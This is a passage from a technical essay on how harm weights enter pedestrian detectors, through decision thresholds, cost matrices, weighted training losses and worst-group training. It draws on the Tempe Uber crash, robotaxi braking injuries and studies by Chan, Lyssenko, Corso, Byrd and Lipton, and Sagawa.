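A threshold of 9.1% corresponds to accepting ten false alarms per avoided miss. When 17% of the boxes at the threshold are real, there are only about five false ones for each real one. In fog, the system therefore discards boxes that a user willing to accept ten false alarms per avoided miss would have kept.

Probabilities can also be wrong because pedestrians are more or less common than they were in the training data. Elkan derives a correction for this. Suppose pedestrians made up one in ten candidates in training but make up one in a hundred on a rural road. The correction then lowers a predicted probability of 50% to 8.3%, just below the threshold for a cost ratio of 10. It assumes that pedestrians and other candidates each look the same in both settings. That may be roughly true when the location changes, but it isn't true in fog, which changes how both look.

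If a model ranks objects in the right order but gets the probabilities wrong, a developer can find the best threshold by trial on labelled data. Flores and colleagues cite a theoretical result that this amounts to recalibrating the model. But this method needs labelled data from the conditions in which the car will drive, and a lot of it when the cost ratio is high. At a ratio of 1,000, the model's probabilities have to be accurate at around one in a thousand. Of 10,000 objects given that probability, only about ten should be pedestrians, so a small test set can't show whether the probability is accurate.

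### More than two classes

With several classes, the rule is to choose the label with the lowest expected cost. A label's expected cost is the sum, over every class the object might really be, of the probability of that class multiplied by the cost of giving the label to an object of that class. Suppose a patch of an image has a 60% chance of being road, a 30% chance of being a car and a 10% chance of being a person, and the costs are as follows.

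| Label chosen | Really road | Really a car | Really a person | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 5 | 20 | 3.5 |
| Car | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The label with the lowest expected cost is "person", the least likely of the three. If every confusion had a cost of 1, the expected cost of a label would be the probability that it is wrong. The three expected costs would then be 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the lowest would belong to "road". With equal costs, the label with the lowest expected cost is always the most likely class. Most image-labelling networks pick the most likely class by default, so their developers have chosen a cost matrix with equal costs, even if they never wrote it down.

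Some developers divide each class's probability by that class's share of the training data, then pick the class with the largest result. This also amounts to a choice of costs, in which the cost of missing a class is one divided by its share. If the training data are 79% road, 20% car and 1% person, missing a person costs twenty times as much as missing a car. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood rule because it picks the class under which the observed image is most probable. It is inverse-frequency weighting applied after training, although the name makes it sound like a technical default.

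### Three cost matrices for one network

Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, were early in treating this choice as an ethical one. The group, from the University of Wuppertal and Volkswagen, used DeepLabv3+, a network that others had already trained on Cityscapes, a public set of urban street images. The network performs semantic segmentation, assigning every pixel to one of 19 classes. The group varied the cost matrix that turned its probabilities into labels, without changing the network.

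Chan and colleagues compared three cost matrices. The "robotistic" matrix gives every confusion the same cost, which is the usual default. The "altruistic" matrix prioritizes everyone in traffic, especially pedestrians. The "egoistic" matrix reflects only the passenger's safety and comfort. To keep the number of costs manageable, they sorted the classes into six groups and set the costs between groups at powers of ten, from 1 to 1,000. Confusions within a group cost 0.1. They also assigned a very high cost to labeling anything as sky, so that the network would not predict it, on the grounds that overlooking the sky is not dangerous.

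They examined persons most closely for the altruistic view and buildings for the egoistic one, presumably because hitting a wall hurts the passenger. The results by pixel for the region of the image where the street usually appears were as follows.

| Matrix | Person recall | Person precision | Building recall | Building precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 99.81% | 41.12% | 93.65% | 22.56% |
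| Robotistic | 94.98% | 89.87% | 94.94% | 80.99% |
| Egoistic | 70.07% | 93.88% | 99.93% | 15.15% |

In the pavement region, the egoistic matrix reduced recall for persons further, to 54.81%, compared with 93.93% for the robotistic matrix and 99.86% for the altruistic one. The same network can therefore miss nearly half of the person pixels on the pavement or almost none on the same images, depending on the matrix.

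The recall and precision figures also show how many false person pixels each matrix produces for the misses it avoids. For every 1,000 person pixels in the street region, the robotistic matrix misses about 50 and wrongly labels about 107 other pixels as persons. The altruistic matrix misses about 2 and wrongly labels about 1,430, so it adds roughly 27 false person pixels for each extra miss it avoids. Someone who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm should prefer the robotistic matrix to the altruistic one, though a matrix somewhere between them would probably be better than either. The egoistic matrix is harder to defend, because it misses about 299 person pixels and wrongly labels about 46 others. It beats the robotistic matrix only if a false person pixel is at least four times as bad as a missed one.

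A network can, however, miss some of a person's pixels without missing the person. Chan and colleagues observe that the network mostly overlooked small parts of people who were partly hidden, for instance behind a car. They also counted the segments that the network missed entirely, and found that with the altruistic matrix it overlooked almost no people but detected a great many who weren't there. The study didn't test the network in a car or with a planner, so it can't show how many of these false detections would have caused a hard stop, or how many of the missed pixels would have mattered.

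Chan and colleagues conclude that a network that outputs probabilities needs some decision rule, that any such rule trades off human lives against other things in the long run, and that better technology won't remove the need for one. They decline to say which cost matrix is right, and they describe their own numbers as ad hoc and not as accurate versions of altruism or egoism. They also leave open how to adjust the costs for class frequencies and what would happen once other software combines the labels with data from other sensors and plans a path.

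Chan and colleagues sketch some ways to choose the costs. A developer could compare consequences, as in the table, or ask the public, whose answers may differ between cultures. A developer could also start from a principle, such as the German ethics commission's rule that protecting individuals comes before all other utilitarian considerations. Chan and colleagues suggest that a strict reading might forbid ever mistaking a human for something else. In the two-class formula, this makes c_FN infinite and the threshold zero, so the car would report a person wherever the probability was not exactly zero. In practice that is nearly everywhere, so the car could not drive. The principle may still be a good reason for a high cost ratio, but the developer has to choose a finite one.

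### Who is hurt by a false alarm

A false alarm can make the car brake suddenly, which can injure the people in it and whoever is behind it. Engineers who fear such injuries may also make it harder for the car to brake at all. Setting the ratio in the thousands, as if false alarms were only an inconvenience, would understate these harms.

The 2018 crash in Tempe that killed Elaine Herzberg shows how that can happen. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software labelled her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing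 to predict that she would cross the car's path.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to respond with a one-second pause, which the company called action suppression. During the pause, the software held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the human operator took over. The operator received no alert when the pause began. Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Avoiding the collision required harder braking than the design allowed, both when the pause began and when it ended. The design did not call for hard braking merely to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

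Uber had some reason to worry about needless stops. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, although the NTSB does not attribute those collisions to false alarms. But the pause was crude because it applied to every emergency, whatever the object and however likely the collision. At its speed, the car travelled about 19 metres during the pause.

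The pause looks more reasonable if the operator is reliable. If an operator catches nine misses out of ten, a miss by the software does a tenth of the expected harm, and a cost ratio of 100 falls to 10. On the crash trip, the operator was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A developer who assigns a lower cost to a miss because there is a human backup therefore needs to know how often the operator is watching the road.

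Volvo, the car's manufacturer, also simulated its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. The simulation assumed perfect sensors. In 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the car slowed enough for her to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allowed, even when it could not avoid a collision.

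More recent records show that braking itself can hurt people. In August 2026, TechCrunch reported on injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, covering test drivers for the robotaxi companies Waymo and Zoox. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the injuries included sprains, back pain and whiplash, and that their number rose as the companies drove more test miles.

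Some of these injuries probably came from false alarms. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026) describes a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked without explanation, and Zoox drivers whose cars stopped for nonexistent road debris. Other stops followed a shutdown of the whole driving system, which is a different kind of fault. Waymo replied that safety is its main priority and pointed to tens of millions of miles driven with human operators. Zoox said that hard braking is sometimes necessary and that the injuries were minimal given the distance its cars had driven. Distance is relevant, but the formula uses the harm per false alarm, which can't be calculated from an injury rate per mile, and nobody has published how many false alarms there were.

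False alarms also hurt vulnerable road users. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, investigated unexpected braking by Zoox cars and concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the cars had contributed to four collisions. Each involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. A recall notice from NHTSA (2025) covers 258 of the company's driving systems and gives two examples of when they might brake hard unexpectedly, one with a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind and the other with a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Zoox fixed the fault with new software. A designer who raises the cost ratio to protect pedestrians may therefore be moving some of the risk onto other people outside the car, such as motorcyclists, as well as onto the people inside it.

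The cost of a false alarm also varies from moment to moment. Suppose that missing a pedestrian costs 100 units, and that a needless stop costs 1 unit on an empty road but 10 with a motorcyclist close behind. The threshold for stopping is then about 0.01 on the empty road and 0.09 with the motorcyclist behind. Elkan allows for costs that differ between examples, as when the loss from a fraudulent payment depends on its size. A single threshold for the whole fleet has to be an average, which is too high for some situations and too low for others. To avoid this, the perception model can pass its probabilities to a planner that also receives data on the traffic behind the car.

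Richman also reports that a Waymo car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver took 175 days off work. The detection was correct but the braking still caused an injury, so the cost of a correct report in the two-class table should not be zero. Elkan warns against measuring a matrix's entries from different baselines, and notes that refusing a loan has the same effect on a bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, a hard stop jolts the occupants whether or not a pedestrian is there. If each hard stop has a cost of 1 and a miss has a cost of *r*, the threshold becomes 1/*r* instead of 1/(1 + *r*). This raises the threshold only from 0.091 to 0.1 when *r* is 10, but from 0.33 to 0.5 when *r* is 2.

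### Reading a harm ratio off a threshold

Medical researchers often use the formula in reverse. In decision curve analysis, a method for judging whether a prediction model would improve treatment decisions, they calculate the harm ratio from the probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would be undecided about treatment. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) explains that someone who would treat at a probability of 10% accepts nine false positives for each true positive. In general, a threshold *t* implies a ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*.

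To calculate the model's net benefit, the analysis divides the number of false positives by that ratio, subtracts the result from the number of true positives, and divides by the number of patients. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and a model with a 10% threshold selects 400 people for biopsy, of whom 130 have it. The 270 needless biopsies offset 30 of the cancers found, so the net benefit is equivalent to finding 100 cancers with no needless biopsies. Giving everyone a biopsy would be equivalent to finding about 56, and giving no one a biopsy would have a net benefit of 0. Plotting the net benefit over a range of thresholds gives the decision curve.

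*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that these comparisons depend on two rates. The model beats treating nobody if the disease rate among the people it selects is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody if the rate among the rest is below the threshold. In the example, the rates are 32.5% and 3.3% and the threshold is 10%, so the model beats both baselines. The same check would work for a pedestrian detector, with "brake for everything" and "brake for nothing" as the baselines.

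A threshold reflects a trade-off but doesn't justify it. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* warns against choosing the threshold from the results, for example by recommending a cancer model for thresholds of 25% to 50% because its curve looks best there. Doctors typically consider a biopsy at a risk of around 10%, so they should not use the model if it does harm at that threshold. A car company would make the same mistake if it chose its cost ratio because its detector performed well at that value.

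Developers who are unsure how much worse one error is than the other can test a range of ratios. Flores and colleagues propose scores that average a model's performance only over the thresholds that somebody could reasonably defend. If people disagree about whether a missed pedestrian is 10 or 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the relevant thresholds run from about 0.01 to 0.09, and the detector's performance at 0.5 is irrelevant. Millard and colleagues caution against simply adding up net benefits at different thresholds, because the measure of benefit differs between thresholds. Choosing how to weight them requires another judgment about how bad each error is.

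In medicine, the patient who will bear both kinds of error can set the threshold, but on the road the two errors mostly harm different people. Calculating the ratio of harms implied by a car's threshold is still useful, because pedestrians and motorcyclists can then object to a specific number.

### The price of fewer misses

The detector that Taylor and colleagues use has a default threshold of 0.25. If its scores were calibrated probabilities, this would mean that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. They also calculate the λ implied by tuning their system for two common metrics. Tuning for F1 implies a λ of about 1.8, which treats a missed object as less than twice as bad as an imaginary one. Tuning for F2, which puts more emphasis on recall, implies a λ of about 6.2.

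A developer can also set a limit on misses, instead of weighting them against false alarms, and accept however many false alarms result. Taylor and colleagues tested a limit of 20% of objects. Staying within it produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image in photographs of fog, rain, snow and sand, and 43 to 117 at night. A threshold chosen for clear days produced far fewer false alarms at night but missed 28% to 36% of the objects. The limit gives people on the road a kind of guarantee, which may appeal to anyone who dislikes trading their safety against comfort, but 117 false alarms in one image would probably make the output useless to a planner.

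Neither approach, as Taylor and colleagues apply it, distinguishes between the people who might be harmed. They use the same λ for every object, so a missed car counts as much as a missed pedestrian. The formula would allow separate values. With a λ of 3 for vehicles and 30 for people, the system would keep a possible vehicle if its probability was at least 25%, and a possible person if it was at least about 3%.

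The rule can only choose among the boxes that the detector proposes, so some objects can be missed even at a very low threshold. In the tests, between 11% and 18% of objects never received a matching box, even at the lowest score the detector was set to report, and no value of λ would have recovered them.

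## Putting harm weights into the training loss

Taylor and colleagues' detector never proposed a box for some objects, and changing the threshold could not recover them. To find more of these objects, a developer has to change the model itself, for instance by multiplying some errors by a weight during training.

### What a weight does to the model

Weighted training replaces the equal factors in the average loss with a separate factor, *w*, for each example:

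(1/*m*) × [ w₁ × L(*h*(x₁), y₁) + w₂ × L(*h*(x₂), y₂) + … + wₘ × L(*h*(xₘ), yₘ) ]

At each step, the training procedure takes a few examples, calculates which way to move each of the model's internal numbers to lower the loss on those examples, and moves the numbers slightly in that direction. An example with a weight of 5 contributes five times as much to that change as it would with a weight of 1.

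The effect is clearest when the model can't tell cases apart. Suppose ten dark shapes in fog look identical to the model, but two are pedestrians and eight are bins. Unweighted training teaches the model to give each shape a 20% chance of being a pedestrian. If pedestrians have a weight of 5, the two pedestrians count as ten against eight bins, and the model learns a probability of 10/18, or 56%. A car that reports a pedestrian when the probability is above 0.5 would now report all ten shapes as pedestrians.

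In general, a weight *w* turns a probability *p* into *wp*/(*wp* + 1 − *p*), which reaches 0.5 when *p* is 1/(1 + *w*). That is Elkan's threshold for a cost ratio of *w*, so in such cases weighting the loss has the same effect as moving the threshold. A developer who does both multiplies the two ratios, so a weight of 5 in training followed by a threshold of 1/6 gives an effective ratio of 25.

Weighting can also change how a model ranks objects, which adjusting a threshold cannot do. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. The line cannot fit all the data, and the weights determine where it fits badly. A detector too small to learn everything might similarly become better at recognising people and worse at recognising vans.

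Showing the model heavily weighted examples more often has the same effect, on average, as weighting their loss. Zadrozny, Langford and Abe (2003) showed that an ordinary learning method minimises expected weighted error if its training examples are drawn in proportion to their weights. Repeating examples can lead a model to memorise the duplicates, so they proposed keeping or discarding each example at random, with a chance of being kept proportional to its weight. If weights run from 1 to 50, this keeps every example with weight 50 and about one in fifty of those with weight 1. To make up for the lost data, they trained several models on different draws and combined them.

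### Weights from frequency and weights from consequence

Class-balancing methods often soften the inverse-frequency rule, for example by taking its square root, so that a class a hundred times rarer gets ten times the weight. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (2019) softens it by assuming that each new example of a class adds less new information than the one before. The *n*th example counts as β^(*n* − 1), where β is slightly below 1, so *n* examples count as (1 − β^*n*)/(1 − β). The class's weight is one divided by that total. With β at 0.999, 10,000 cars count as about 1,000 and 100 strollers as about 95, so a stroller gets about 10.5 times the weight of a car.

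*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) sets its weights by location in the image. The paper is about a model that generates video of how a traffic scene might develop. When all parts of the image have equal weight, the background dominates the loss, and the model generates ordinary scenes well but predicts the behaviour of other road users poorly. The paper therefore adds weight to the areas around those road users. This is closer to weighting by harm than weighting by rarity is, but the boxes drawn around road users to set the weights do not distinguish a lorry from a child.

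Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, starts from consequences. The task is to predict, about five seconds ahead, whether a simulated robot will run into trouble. Straying from its route has a cost of 1, a near-miss 5 and a collision 25. Each training example gets the weight

*w* = 1 + λ*c*

where *c* is the cost and λ sets how much costs matter. With λ at 2, the weights are 1 for normal driving and 3, 11 and 51 for the three failures. The added 1 compresses the ratios, so a near-miss counts 3.7 times as much as a detour, although its stated cost is five times as high.

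An adaptive version raises the weight further when the robot is moving fast, when it is near an obstacle or when its sensor readings are uncertain. Ferzana compared these methods using logistic regression, a simple model that draws one straight boundary between the classes.

| Method | Near-misses predicted | False-alarm rate | Cost of missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights from class frequency | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
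| Threshold moved after training | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed consequence weights | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Adaptive consequence weights | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

Each method that finds more near-misses also raises more false alarms. When Ferzana set both weighted models to a false-alarm rate of about 33%, the adaptive one found 98.6% of near-misses and the fixed one 98.4%. Almost all of the adaptive model's apparent advantage therefore came from flagging more moments as dangerous. Ferzana did not compare the moved threshold this way, so it might do nearly as well as the fixed weights at the same false-alarm rate. The fixed weights made the model slightly worse overall at ranking dangerous moments above safe ones.

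The main simulation contained no collisions, so Ferzana built a harder one with 108 collisions. Fixed weights raised the share of collision cases predicted from 85.0% to 96.6%, but also raised false alarms from 23.5% to 41.3%. Adaptive weights predicted 98.4% of collision cases, but raised an alarm in 80% of safe cases. Ferzana considers this trade-off defensible only where contact would be catastrophic. The harm weights of 1, 5 and 25 are an engineering judgement, though smaller weights of 1, 2 and 5 still raised the share of near-misses found to 96.0%.

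### A loss for pedestrians close to the car

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, apply the idea to individual pedestrians. They start from focal loss, which many detectors use because most of the places they examine are empty background. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer, the loss is

−α × (1 − *p*)^γ × log *p*

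where α is a constant. With γ at 2, the middle factor is 0.81 for an answer the model gives only 10% and 0.01 for one it gives 90%. Easy examples therefore almost drop out of training. This is a weight for difficulty, whatever the consequences of a mistake.

Lyssenko and colleagues add a criticality score, κ, between 0 and 1. For each pedestrian, they calculate every position the person could reach as time passes, and every position the car could reach along its lane. The earliest moment at which the two areas overlap is the worst-case time to collision. A slow car can't reach much, so someone standing right beside it may seem safe by this measure, and the score therefore includes distance too. Each part equals 1 minus the square of the time or distance as a fraction of a chosen maximum, and time counts double:

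κ = (2 × time score + distance score) / 3

A pedestrian at half the maximum time and half the maximum distance scores 0.75 on both parts, so κ is 0.75. The new loss replaces the exponent γ with γ − κ. For everything other than pedestrians, κ is 0 and the loss is unchanged.

A smaller exponent increases the loss unevenly. The table compares the most critical pedestrian (κ = 1) with an uncritical one. The last column gives the slope of the loss with respect to the detector's raw score, which determines how strongly the example influences the model's training.

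| Probability the detector gives the pedestrian | Loss multiplied by | Pull multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.7 |

The weighting increases the gradient mostly for critical pedestrians the detector already recognises. For those it badly misses, the gradient is slightly smaller than before. This is strange for a loss meant to prevent misses, and a plain multiplier such as 1 + κ would avoid it.

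Lyssenko and colleagues trained two detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on front-camera images from nuScenes. They counted a pedestrian as critical if the worst-case time to collision was under 1.7 seconds and the distance under 20 metres. The validation data contained 159 such pedestrians, about 2% of the total.

| Detector | Loss | Recall, critical pedestrians | Found, out of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
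| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 2 | 0.881 | 140 |
| RetinaNet | Focal, γ = 1 | 0.899 | 143 |
| RetinaNet | Safety-adapted | 0.906 | 144 |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 2 | 0.918 | 146 |
| FCOS | Focal, γ = 1 | 0.830 | 132 |
| FCOS | Safety-adapted | 0.950 | 151 |

The gains over the usual focal loss are four people for RetinaNet and five for FCOS. Even if the new versions found everyone the old ones had found, chance alone would put all four differences in the same direction one time in eight, and all five one time in sixteen. Retraining a network from a different random start can also change which people it finds, and the results include no repeated runs. RetinaNet found three of its four extra people when γ was simply set to 1 for every object. Both detectors improved, and FCOS did so at every level of visibility, which is somewhat reassuring, but I would treat this only as a promising pilot result.

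The choice of criticality formula seems to matter little. Distance alone gave both detectors the same critical recall as the full score, but lower precision.

Among other pedestrians, RetinaNet found about 15 more in an intermediate, potentially critical group, but its recall for non-critical ones fell by 0.8 percentage points, which is at least 27 people. It therefore probably missed more pedestrians in total. That may well be a good trade-off, since most of those people were further away and the car would have had more time to detect them. However, κ measures urgency but not injury, so a child and an adult in the same position get the same weight. The new loss also doesn't penalise dangerous false alarms more heavily than others, which Lyssenko and colleagues leave for future work.

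### Deriving the weight from what the error leads to

Time and distance are proxies for the harm a miss would cause. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, estimate that harm directly. They assume a fixed controller, the software that acts on the perception model's output. For each situation and each possible error, they calculate what the controller would do, what would happen next, and the resulting harm, either on average or in the worst share of cases. They call the result the risk function.

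One of their examples is a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. If the pendulum leans slightly to the right, a model that overestimates the lean still makes the motor push in the correct direction. If the model estimates that it is upright, the motor does nothing and the pendulum may fall. Ordinary squared error penalises both mistakes equally.

Corso and colleagues use the risk function in two ways. They add it to the loss, multiplied by a constant, and they use it to decide which training images to generate. The second method favours situations according to

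(risk with the worst error) − (risk with no error)

A situation gets a low value if even a correct report from the model would not prevent disaster. Situations with just enough time to act get the highest values.

They tested both methods on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to detect other aircraft, in 1,000 encounters that would all end in a near-collision if it did nothing. The extra loss term reduced near-collisions slightly, the chosen images reduced them by 33%, and the two together reduced them by 37%. On a separate set of evenly sampled images, average recall rose only from 0.38 to 0.39 and precision from 0.78 to 0.79, so an average error rate would have shown almost no benefit. The detector made about as many mistakes as before, but fewer of them when they could lead to a near-collision.

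Of the three approaches, this is the most convincing way to calculate a harm weight, but it depends on the simulation and on what the designer counts as harm. Corso and colleagues assume that false alarms reduce efficiency without affecting collision risk, which would be wrong for a car with a motorcyclist close behind. A road version that counted only whether a collision happened would also give little weight to a pedestrian the car could no longer avoid. Braking would still reduce the speed of impact and might save the pedestrian's life, so the designer would have to measure harm by injury.

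### When the network fits all its training data

A weight determines which errors a model makes when it has to make some. Large neural networks can often get every training example right, which leaves no training errors to trade off against each other. If every loss is zero, multiplying some of them by 50 doesn't change the total loss.

Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each and weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights had a large effect on how many test pictures the networks labelled as dogs, but this effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks trained with different ratios agreed on an average of 82% of test pictures, compared with 78% for networks trained with the same ratio from different random starts.

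The usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, but long training can still make the weights lose their effect. In simple linear models, it moves the boundary between two classes to the position that leaves the widest gap on either side. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) explains that a weight of 5 amounts to five copies of the same point, and adding copies doesn't change the widest gap. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this fading effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves related results for very wide networks, including for methods that keep changing the weights to favour the worst-served group. Its proofs assume very long training, and real networks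 may behave differently.

Ferzana's tests include a possible example. On 5,441 samples from a real wall-following robot, weighting raised logistic regression's recall for sharp evasive turns from 67.9% to 100%. A neural network's recall stayed at 88.5%, which Ferzana thinks was probably because the network was large for so little data.

### Getting the effect back

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, but the rare ones only by step 183. With weights, it improved on all four together by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the weights change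 only the order of learning.

Developers probably stop training many detectors well before that point. Lyssenko and colleagues trained with the new loss for only about four passes through the data. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle in a language model that developers usually fine-tune for three or four. Corso and colleagues trained their aircraft detector for 200 passes, and the extra loss term achieved much less than the new images did. That fits the theory, although they did not test this explanation. Early stopping is not a dependable fix either, since Zhai and colleagues point to tests on real applications in which reweighting methods brought no significant improvement even with it.

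Another remedy is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large internal numbers that makes the network fit its training data less completely. Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of weighting, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) also found that the effect appears early in training and that L2 regularisation restores part of it, but weighting did not help deep networks trained on unbalanced image classes. Zhai and colleagues proved that the penalty restores the effect only if it is large enough to make the model noticeably worse on its training data. Discarding examples, unlike weighting them, changes which points the network has to fit. When Byrd and Lipton discarded some of the pictures of one of two animals, their networks labelled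 more test pictures as the other, and weighting the loss to offset the imbalance did not correct this.

Wang and colleagues replaced the usual loss, which shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident, with one that shrinks more slowly, so that weights still have an effect after the model has fitted all the training data. Test accuracy was up to 9% better than with the usual weighted loss. In their theory, though, the rare class needs a weight equal to the cube of the imbalance between the classes, which is about 1,000 if the other class is ten times as common.

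Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found a similar gap between the intended weight and the one that works. They studied the common practice of retraining only the last layer of a trained network. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data, the traditional weight on its examples is 4. When the last layer has one adjustable number for every five examples, their formula shows that equalising the two classes' error rates takes a weight of 7. When it has two or more for every five, no finite weight equalises them. Weighting also worked better than discarding common examples, especially when data were scarce.

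These results concern rare classes, but the same difficulty applies to harm. A developer who believes that missing a pedestrian is ten times as bad as a false alarm can't assume that a weight of 10 in the loss will make the finished detector trade off the two errors at that rate. The developer has to count both kinds of error on new data to find out. A company that discloses its training weights therefore hasn't shown how often its cars miss pedestrians.

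### Few examples and faulty labels

Severe cases are rare, so a large harm weight makes training depend on a small number of images. Suppose 9,900 ordinary examples have a weight of 1 and 100 images of pedestrians in danger have a weight of 50. The effective size of this dataset is about 850 examples instead of 10,000, according to a standard formula from survey statistics (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights). The model may learn the particular coats and street corners in those 100 images and do no better with other pedestrians.

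A wrong label among the 100 also counts as much as fifty wrong labels elsewhere. Lyssenko and colleagues found such errors when they converted nuScenes's three-dimensional boxes into boxes on the front camera's images. Some pedestrians who were visible only to the side cameras appeared as boxes with nobody in them. They removed these boxes by checking whether each person was within the front camera's field of view. Someone beside the car can be very close to it, so without this check some of the empty boxes would probably have received high criticality scores, and training would have pushed the detector strongly to detect people who weren't there.

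Lowering the weights on the severe cases would reduce both problems, but also some of the protection the weights were meant to provide. New images are better if the developer can get them. A group of 1,000 different images of pedestrians in danger at a weight of 5 has the same total weight as 100 images at 50. The effective size of the dataset rises from about 850 to about 6,400, and a wrong label in the group counts five times instead of fifty.

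## Training for the worst-served group

In weighted training, a developer has to decide how much each kind of error should count. In worst-group training, the developer instead chooses only the groups, and the training procedure focuses most on whichever group the model currently serves worst.

### A weight that moves

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, set out a widely used version called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. The developer sorts the training examples into groups, such as vehicles and pedestrians. Ordinary training weights each group by its share of the data. If L₁ to Lₖ are the average losses of *k* groups, group DRO instead minimises

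max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

The groups' shares don't appear in this formula, so a group with 500 examples can determine the result as easily as one with 9,500.

Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which trained only on the worst group at each step, was sometimes unstable. Their algorithm gives each group a weight and changes the weights gradually. At each step, it takes an example, multiplies the weight of its group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. It then adjusts the model as in ordinary training, but multiplies the adjustment by the group's weight.

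Suppose vehicles and pedestrians both start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 0.8, and η is 1, which is much larger than in practice. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.35 and 0.65. After a second round, they are 0.23 and 0.77. If the model improves so much on pedestrians that vehicles have the higher loss, weight starts to shift back toward vehicles.

For simple models with a convex (single-valley) loss, Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed set of weights would give the same result as training for the worst-served group, but finding those weights requires solving the worst-group problem first. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

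Group DRO has the same weakness as fixed weights when a network fits all its training data, because every training loss, including the highest, is then close to zero. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In Waterbirds, the model must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but most waterbirds in the training pictures appear against water, so it can rely on the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where blond men are rare, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI). The table gives accuracy on new examples from the worst-served group.

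| Task | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With full training, group DRO helped substantially on only one task. With early stopping, it helped on all three, and average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points lower than with average-loss training. A strong L2 penalty worked about as well on the two image tasks but not on the sentence task. Early stopping without group DRO led to very low accuracy on the rare birds, because a network that can't fit every example loses accuracy on the small groups first.

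Sagawa and colleagues also compared group DRO with inverse-frequency weights, tuning both. On the two image tasks, the weights came fairly close to group DRO in worst-group accuracy, with 88.0% against 91.4% and 83.3% against 88.9%. On MultiNLI, the weights reached only 64.8%, below the 66.4% of ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

### Which pedestrians detectors miss

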